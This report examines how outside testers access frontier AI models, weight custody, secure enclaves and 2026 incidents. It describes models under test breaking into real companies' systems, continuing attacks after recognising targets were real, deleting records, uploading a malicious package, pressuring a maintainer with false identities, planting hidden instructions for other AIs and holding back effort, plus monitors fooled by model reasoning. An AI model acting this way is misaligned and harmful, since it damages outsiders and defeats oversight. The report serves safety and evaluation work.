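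Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help), its trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack, and its automated tests on known biological weapons. In a footnote, it said it had not directly compared this version with the final Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable for two versions of one model, but Anthropic had both and could have compared them.

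Evaluators can check whether the two versions are equally capable by giving both the same harmless tasks, which neither should refuse. A precise comparison takes many tasks. Suppose each version attempts 200, and the helpful-only version completes 60% while the final one completes 62%. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly ten percentage points, so the final model might be almost 12 points better. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 tasks. Even if the versions matched on harmless tasks, they might still differ on dangerous ones.

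Evaluators can also avoid the problem by designing tests that a normal model won't refuse. Anthropic ran its automated tests related to new biological weapons on the final Mythos 5 rather than the helpful-only version, because they involved general biological prediction and didn't provoke refusals. It also used the final model in an exercise in which teams of biologists used it to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge did better than all three teams that had it, and Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence of how far the model could substitute for rare expertise.

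Alternatively, a developer can let testers repeat key tests on the final version. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Helpful-only versions can also hold back on harmful tasks. Anthropic had another model review 2,440 transcripts from its capability tests for signs that the model was refusing or holding back, and researchers checked the nine it flagged. Eight came from the helpful-only version, fewer than one in 200 of that version's 1,700 transcripts. In six of the eight, it considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In the other two, it intended not to try too hard at a harmful part of the task. Anthropic could not tell whether this had made the answers worse, and thought the effect on its conclusions was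 small. The reviewing model could have missed cases where the reluctance never showed in the text.

Results about behaviour transfer less well than results about ability, because the extra training is meant to change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic ran a light version of its usual behavioural tests on the helpful-only Mythos 5, the model rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative, much like the ordinary version. But it often recognised that a request was improper and helped anyway. Anthropic left out the scores for cooperation with misuse because a helpful-only model is expected to do badly on them. Tests of whether a model deceives its users or sabotages its work should therefore use the version that will be released.

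Results from testing safeguards on one version or model may also not apply to another. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic worked with, had found a way past an earlier version of the cyber safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Most of Anthropic's private testers and the participants in a public competition attacked Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. The public competition's participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two individual tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. The public competition's results are good evidence about the classifier that the two models share but weaker evidence about Fable 5, which has a different probe.

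### The version a thief would want

A helpful-only version is the most useful one to steal, because a thief wouldn't need to trick it into helping with an attack. It could also be misused without being stolen. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to carry out a cyberattack.

The extra danger from a helpful-only version depends on what gets stolen. Someone who steals the ordinary weights escapes the classifiers and can train the refusals away, so stealing the helpful-only weights instead would only save them some work. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think states were prioritising this.

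The difference is much larger with a stolen login. A thief who can only send prompts usually can't retrain the model, so an ordinary account's refusals and classifiers still apply. A login to an unprotected endpoint gives access without them. Outsiders have already gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

Developers build helpful-only versions for their own tests, so these versions would exist even if developers refused to share them. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only Opus 4.7 as the automated attacker against Fable 5. Giving an outside tester access adds another login and, if the tester receives the weights, another copy of the model. The developer can limit the risk from the extra login by lifting only the safeguards that must be off for the test, as in Anthropic's plan for biologists.

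Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases. These records could help the company notice a stolen login, but they might also contain a government's test questions. Anthropic announced the policy for business customers and did not mention an exception for government testers.

Unfiltered models have also caused trouble without being stolen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that the company's models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards in the UK AISI incident and in three earlier ones where they broke into real computer systems. After those three, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August, it was lifting the pause and planning new rules for outside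 testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The pause shut out testers who had nothing to do with the incidents, just after the results had shown how much there was to test.

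## Whether testers receive weights, and where the tested model runs

A developer can offer a version of a model with no safeguards through an endpoint, so even very deep tests don't require it to give anyone the model's weights. Testers certainly get this kind of access. It is much harder to establish whether any of them has also held the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer doesn't publish.

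### Six places to run a tested model

Developers can store weights in encrypted form, so that a server needs a decryption key to use them. Anyone with that key and the encrypted file has the model itself, whereas the API key that a tester sends with each prompt only lets its holder query the model.

Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and an administrator with enough privileges can read them there. Whoever administers the machine therefore effectively has the weights, regardless of who owns them under the contract.

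The table shows who would normally control what in each arrangement, though a contract could change some of the entries.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who holds the decryption keys | Who holds the logs of prompts | Who can delete the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud servers under the developer's account | Developer, on the cloud company's disks | Developer, sometimes through the cloud company's key service | Developer; the cloud company logs machine use | Developer gives the order, the cloud company carries it out |
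| Developer's premises, with visiting testers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Secure enclave | Developer keeps the original; a working copy runs where neither side can read it | Developer, which releases a key only to the approved enclave | Whoever the two sides agree on | The enclave's software, at shutdown |
| Government classified network | The government or its cloud contractor | Depends on the contract | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor |
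| Tester's own machines | Tester | Tester | Tester | Tester |

In the first three arrangements, the tester uses a served version of the model. The last uses a transferred copy. A model on the classified network is also a transferred copy unless only the developer's staff can administer the machines there.

Testers who visit the developer's premises can see more material without taking any of it away. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, staff screening, supervised reading rooms and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR's team at Anthropic works in roughly this way, using company laptops and office space, though employee-like access need not include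 permission to open the weight files.

The logs matter more to a government than to most private testers, because they can contain information the tester never meant to send. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer). Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the model is running on a developer's server, anything like this that the agent writes down passes through that server.

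Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. The tester has to trust the developer to follow them, since she can't see what the server keeps.

If the tester receives a copy of the weights, the developer has to trust the tester to delete it. If every copy is encrypted, the tester can make them all unusable by destroying the decryption keys, which is quicker and more reliable than finding and deleting each file. But nobody can prove that an administrator didn't copy the decrypted weights from memory before the keys were destroyed.

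### What a tester would gain from a copy

Holding the weights would solve several problems that testers have with endpoints. The developer would not see their prompts or limit how many they sent. Testers could also examine any activation or gradient, and could repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

Giving testers the weights would also be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A tester would need at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load it, and many more for large-scale tests. The developer might also have to hand over the software that runs the model efficiently, which is a trade secret too. A small evaluator would probably rent the chips from a cloud company, which could also lose the weights.

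Stealing the file would be much easier than running it. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in about 13 minutes.

Because of these burdens, probably few testers want the weights for their own sake. An API can give them most of the same tools. The strongest remaining reason for a government to want its own copy is to keep its questions secret.

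### The evidence on transferred weights

Isaac and colleagues come closest to stating that evaluators have received closed weights. They write that important outside evaluations historically required either the evaluators to hand over their prompts or the developer to hand over its weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data that its owners won't share, describes the same choice in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

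Neither source names a developer that sent its weights or a tester that received them. Both were announcing a technology meant to remove the need to choose between sharing weights and giving API access, so they had a reason to present the two options as equally familiar. The remark may describe real transfers of weights, perhaps for smaller companies' models, or only a hypothetical alternative to an API.

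Other evidence, however, suggests that evaluators have not received closed models' weights. Charnock and colleagues knew of no evaluator that had examined a closed model's internals by January 2026, and one that held the weights would almost certainly have done so. But they relied on published reports, existing literature and discussions with experts, so they could easily have missed a confidential transfer to a government.

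The best clues about UK AISI's access are in its account of the July 2026 incident. AISI ran all 122 attempts, using seven models, in its own research environment. That environment included the virtual machines that ran the agents' commands, but the models themselves could still have been running on the developers' servers. AISI could also switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which suggests that it hadn't received only the weights, since those would have come without classifiers.

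When UK AISI discovered the incident, it stopped the related tests and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It could have disabled access by blocking accounts or by shutting down a server of its own. Together, these details suggest that the institute was using served versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't rule out the institute having its own copies, because a developer could install its classifiers on the institute's machines along with the model.

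The evidence about CAISI is thinner. NIST says that developers "provide" the centre with models, which could mean files or logins. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention weights in their September 2025 accounts of working with the two institutes. Sharing weights would have been unusual, and both companies were advertising their openness, so they would probably have mentioned it unless they thought that announcing it would attract thieves.

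In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to "share model access", according to the AI Security Institute. If the developer hosts the model, this could mean that it opens accounts for both institutes, or that one institute lets the other's staff use its accounts. If an institute has a copy of the weights, it could mean sending that copy abroad. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December, but joint testing requires only that both can query the model.

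Among contracted evaluators, METR has been the clearest about how it accessed a model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, so for that model it used a served version rather than the weights.

METR's use of an API for GPT-5.6 Sol is documented. No one has named a contracted evaluator that received closed weights. The published accounts discussed here do not state whether UK AISI or CAISI received them, though it is much more likely that both institutes tested served versions. A minister or a developer could clarify this in one sentence without revealing anything about a particular product.

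Both institutes can hold the weights of open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a statement that an institute keeps model weights on its machines would not show that a company had given it the weights of a closed model.

### What "classified environments" could mean

CAISI's agreements with developers "support testing in classified environments", but NIST didn't say whether any such test had taken place.

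A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so a tester working on one can't send prompts to a developer's public servers. There are three main ways around this.

The developer can place the model inside the network, either on government machines or on a cloud that a contractor runs for classified work. The tester then queries a local endpoint, so the questions and answers stay inside the network.

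Alternatively, the government can build a special connection to the developer. A filtering device could inspect every message crossing the connection, but a classified question would still be classified when it reached the developer, so the developer's servers and the staff who run them would need government approval to handle secrets. The weights would stay with the developer, but part of its data centre would in effect join the classified network.

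The third way is to keep only part of the test secret. Testers could put unclassified questions to the model over the internet, carry the answers into a secure room, and have cleared experts mark them against classified information. The developer would see the questions but not which answers were dangerously accurate. This method fits the words "testing in classified environments" reasonably well, and the developer would not have to transfer the weights. It would work well enough for a fixed list of questions about weapons, but badly for an agent that had to act inside a secret simulated network, because each step would depend on the last.

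NIST hasn't said which of these CAISI uses. One documented case of the first kind involves a different agency. Anthropic wrote that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been assessing whether the company's models might help spread such weapons. This work began in April 2024. Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security policy, told Wired in October 2025 that the company had deployed a then-frontier version of Claude in a top-secret environment so the NNSA could test it. The agency went on to test later Claude models in its secure cloud.

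This shows that a developer has put a closed model inside a classified system for a safety test. Anthropic didn't explain who administered the servers or held the decryption keys, so it's unclear whether NNSA staff could copy the weights. Anthropic also didn't say in its post whether the models were unreleased at the time.

Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic then used it outside the classified system, on ordinary Claude traffic. A government can thus help protect a public model without publishing its secret test questions.

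Executive Order 14409 makes it more urgent to decide where the tested model runs. If the tasks in its cyber benchmarking are classified, the government can't send them to a developer's ordinary endpoint. It then has to host the model or connect to an approved server, and finish the test within 30 days. If it adopted the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors, a centre might keep the copy of the model in its secure facility, and a contractor would be responsible for it.

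The framework that might explain this has not been published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a piece for the legal site Lawfare, adds that it's unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if the framework allows sharing, keeping a copy on an American classified network would make it harder, because British testers would need permission to enter the network as well as to use the model.

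### Closed models that governments run for their own use

Governments also use closed models for their own work, and developers have been more open about where those models run. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it would deploy o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share the supercomputer. OpenAI said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety in nuclear work.

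Running a model on a laboratory's supercomputer means putting its weights there. If the laboratory administers the machine, a government customer holds a transferred copy of the weights. The announcement didn't cover who would hold the decryption keys or what would happen to the weights when a newer model replaced the old one.

Microsoft had already done something similar for American intelligence agencies. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had put a GPT-4 model on a cloud cut off from the internet. Microsoft set the model up to read an agency's files without learning from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. Otherwise, the weights themselves would have become classified and much harder to return or reuse.

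In such a cloud, the agency that uses the model may never hold its weights. Amazon's commercial service Bedrock, which rents out other companies' models, works this way. According to Amazon's documentation, the Bedrock team controls the accounts in which the models run, the models' developers have no access to those accounts, and customers get an endpoint. The cloud provider can therefore hold a transferred copy of a model that neither the developer nor the user controls.

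Since 2025 Google has sold Gemini on hardware that customers can keep in their own buildings, disconnected from the internet if they wish. The hardware's Nvidia chips can encrypt data while processing it, which is meant to keep the customer from reading the model and Google from reading the prompts.

These cases show that a developer can install a closed model inside a government's secure environment, but they are weaker evidence that this can be done for testing before release. A paying customer can wait for the installation and may accept a model that has been on sale for months. Microsoft reportedly spent 18 months preparing its isolated system. A safety institute may have only a week with a checkpoint, which may change in that time. But the NNSA's repeated tests of Claude suggest that once a government has the machines and the approvals, it can install each new model far more quickly.

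A company that has placed its weights on a government supercomputer can't easily argue against deeper access for testers by saying that no government system is safe enough to hold the weights. It can still argue that a laboratory built to guard nuclear secrets is safer than a small evaluator's office.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave is a part of a computer that the computer's administrator can't look into. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so a program can run on data that the machine's owner never sees. For an evaluation, the developer supplies the weights and the tester supplies the prompts.

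A test then goes through these steps:

1. The two sides agree on the exact program that will run, including what it may output and to whom.
2. The enclave starts. The hardware takes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program, and signs the fingerprints with a key built into the chip.
3. An attestation service checks the signatures. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the program it approved.
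4. If they match, each side sends its encrypted secrets over a channel that only the enclave can unlock.
5. The enclave runs the program and releases only the agreed results.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases its working memory.

The third step removes much of the need for the two sides to trust each other. It works even if the machine is in a data centre that belongs to one of them. But they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the attestation service.

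Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless. A dishonest tester could write a program that prints the weights and labels them as test results, and a dishonest developer could propose one that sends the tester's prompts back to the developer. Someone on each side has to read the code, which was the slow part in practice.

### The 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic

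OpenMined ran the first trial with a safety institute in 2024, working with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, believed it was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation involving two organisations.

Each organisation kept its secrets on a small cluster of servers, along with fake versions in the same format. The enclave ran on a third set of machines, in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher could write a test using only the fake versions, then submit the code with rules on what it could read and release. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded every action. Only the researcher who started the run received the results.

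The trial used GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download, in place of Claude. It used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. UK AISI therefore did not receive Anthropic's weights in the trial, or even query them.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation and file transfer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people used the rest to write, check and approve the test.

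That is quick for one fixed set of questions, but it would seriously burden a tester who works by trial and error. If she revised an attack 50 times and each revision needed another 27 minutes of approval, the two organisations would spend over 22 hours in meetings. They could avoid most of this by approving a single program that accepts new prompts as it runs, if the developer is willing to let the tester send prompts that the developer will never see.

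Trask and colleagues had also planned to judge the method by how much the participants trusted it and how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but they give no figures for either. Approval might well take longest when the weights are real, since a company's lawyers and security staff would have to agree to something they had never done before.

The trial left several technical problems unsolved. The tester could see the model's full architecture, which wouldn't be acceptable for an unreleased product. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. GPT-2 is also so small that even its largest version would fill only about three of an H100's 80 gigabytes, while a trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over many enclaves that constantly exchange data.

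That exchange creates a new weakness, because an observer could learn something about the model from the timing of the messages between chips, even without being able to read them. Trask and colleagues list this for further research and note that attackers broke into earlier enclaves by similar indirect means. Speed seems less of a worry, since they cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the chips themselves.

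### The 2026 trial with Singapore's institute

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with a real closed model. Isaac and colleagues called it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side can see the other's secrets. The participants included the Singapore AI Safety Institute; AVERI, an American non-profit that studies AI auditing; and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks.

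The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined, whose software managed the process, AVERI tested it first with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's institute then tested it with its own prompts. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

This was a large advance on the GPT-2 trial because both sides had something to lose. A safety institute's program ran on the weights inside a machine, but the institute couldn't take away a copy.

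The trial is less relevant to testing before release. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been publicly available for about a year and was the smallest and cheapest model in its family, so Google had far less to fear from a leak than it would with its newest model. The testers also had only black-box access, which meant they could send prompts and see the answers.

Google owned both the model and the data centre, but in principle an enclave prevents the machine's owner from seeing inside. A government with secret test questions would still want to know who ran the attestation service. If Google ran it, the institute would be relying on Google to prove that Google couldn't see the questions.

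Double-blind testing removes one risk, but it also removes a safeguard against misuse. A developer that can't see prompts can't notice if someone uses a stolen login to produce attack plans, or collects answers to train a rival model. The two sides could agree on limits inside the enclave, such as a maximum number of prompts, but the developer still couldn't monitor what the model was being used for.

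Agent tests would be harder still, because an agent has to send commands to other machines and read the results, and each connection is a way out of the enclave. Testers could put the whole simulated network inside the enclave, or they could let the model send commands out to their own sandbox, roughly as UK AISI already does. With the second option, the enclave would protect the weights and prompts but wouldn't stop the agent from misbehaving on the tester's side, as agents did at UK AISI in July.

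Enclaves might be most useful for access that developers now refuse. A tester could submit a program that searches the model's activations for signs of deception and releases only a score. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could make white-box access suitable for the most important evaluations. But they say the tools must first become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still needed all the parties online at once.

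American testers may try this as well. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined to run evaluations that meet the security requirements of both developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The collaboration could let CAISI keep its test questions from a developer without taking custody of the weights, though a classified test would still need an enclave on a machine approved for classified information.

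## How access has failed at evaluators and vendors

The failures that became public in 2026 were of two kinds. Outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach a restricted Anthropic model, and models under test broke into the systems of unrelated companies. Neither involved a tester copying a model's weights, which a secure enclave would prevent. The standard example of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

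### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to about 40 companies, which were to use the model to strengthen their defences. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly began using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported this, and Fortune relayed it in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

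According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group relied partly on that person's access. It guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data that hackers stole from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced that theft to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

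The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story. It reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Tom's Hardware reported that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models. None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained any model weights.

Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". A spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems and had stayed within the vendor's environment, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. In late April, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have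 published findings since.

Neither Fortune nor Tom's Hardware named the contractor or described its work as evaluation, and Anthropic referred only to a vendor. The contractor might have been testing models, supplying training data or doing something else. The case still matters for evaluators, who are also outsiders with accounts on a developer's systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, a login issued for one purpose helped people reach a model that the login's holder was not supposed to use. A secret address is little protection against someone who has a valid account and knows how the company names things.

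David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. By that reasoning, a small team of evaluators adds little risk, although evaluators often get versions with fewer safeguards. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have breached the model is speculation, because a group getting in with a contractor's help is poor evidence of what a foreign state has done.

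Evaluators have also had security problems. In March, thieves took METR's key for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

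### How a tested model can attack from someone else's network

In an agent test, the model's weights can stay in the developer's data centre while the harness runs the model's commands on a machine in the test environment. If that machine can reach the internet, the model can attack any public website, and the victim will see the attack coming from the test environment's network.

It therefore matters who runs the environment as well as who holds the weights. The developer can stop the model by closing the endpoint, and can read the model's commands if it keeps logs. But whoever runs the environment decides which connections are open and is best placed to see where the traffic goes.

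The first big case of 2026 happened in OpenAI's own test. On 21 July the company disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to eWeek, the models were looking for solutions to the benchmark used in the test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

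### Four Anthropic cases with one testing partner

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model broke into real systems at a total of three organisations.

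Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise that used an environment from Irregular, one of Anthropic's testing partners. Anthropic's prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the review.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported, in September, that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and continued the attack.

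Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from that system and used them to reach one of the company's databases.

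The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application with basic, well-known methods. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking.

Anthropic reported no exposure of its weights, sensitive internal systems or customer data. The tests ran on separate infrastructure, and no model tried to copy itself elsewhere. The models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training, so these were not helpful-only versions. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

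The first review also missed a case. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. OffSeq reports that the model retrieved stored passwords, changed account settings and reached personal data. Anthropic preliminarily judged this incident no more severe than the other three.

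Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth case changed the timeline. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incident to April, but tests built by the same partner now appeared to have been open to the internet, at least some of the time, since January.

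Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

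Mythos 5 tended to explain away the warning signs, so testers can't rely on a model to notice that its environment is misconfigured. Better instructions might have been enough if the models had been honestly mistaken. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

### Meta's case and the shared supplier

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cyber test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). The Information first reported the incident in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the company's internal systems.

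Meta had not named the affected company, identified the systems involved or said whether the model reached any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular had notified the company.

Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Cyber Daily. Irregular said the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that no issues remained open. It also said it was preparing a paper on running such tests safely.

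Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Cyber Daily it was "simply ridiculous" that three of the biggest AI companies had run into more or less the same problem. Anthropic and Meta shared a supplier, Irregular, which explains most of the overlap between their cases. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI models, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. OpenAI's Hugging Face case differed because the models had to break out of their environment.

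A specialist that works for several developers can build better tests than any of them could alone, but it can also make the same mistake with all of them. If one developer had checked the connection and told Irregular, the warning might have protected the others too.

Although Meta had hired a specialist, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter in August questioning Meta's own containment, its ability to detect unusual activity, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Her questions seem fair because, while Irregular may have left the connection open, developers decide whether a model runs without safeguards.

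### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The incident took place between 25 and 28 July, during the 122 runs that compared two simulated networks. AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

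In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to pressure one of them into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break into the institute's other systems. But it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. A less careful maintainer might have passed malicious code on to everyone who used the software.

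Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run may therefore have led to others.

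The tests also had faults that made misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompts also did not specifically forbid agents from using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

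General security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring for the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a follow-up for the institute by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in settings where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

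### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic's earlier security work concentrated on its own systems. In April, Anthropic started a company-wide effort that reduced how many accounts could reach model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It admitted in August that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

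It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Taken literally, that includes government institutes. The main ones are:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model's API.
- The evaluator keeps API keys outside the sandbox and checks the whole configuration before each evaluation.
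- The tested model first tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, so that the evaluator can find the holes.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- A monitor follows the run live and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

The prompt must also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and gives the model a reason to think that any real website it finds is part of the simulation.

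UK AISI made similar changes and now requires a justification for any internet access in its cyber tests. AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. METR checked its own evaluations and, as of the end of August, had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them. It also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with permission to hear confidential information from staff.

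A sealed sandbox makes tests less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools. An evaluator can put common tools inside the sandbox, but can't predict everything a strong model might need. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Monitoring is not fully reliable either. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the three incidents it had disclosed in July. But its slower monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Network traffic is less open to this kind of misreading. A traffic alert exposed the incident at UK AISI, so evaluators have good reason to monitor connections as well as transcripts.

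### LLaMA as the case of leaked weights

Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023. After the weights appeared on BitTorrent, Meta could not switch the model off, which was still possible in all the cases above.

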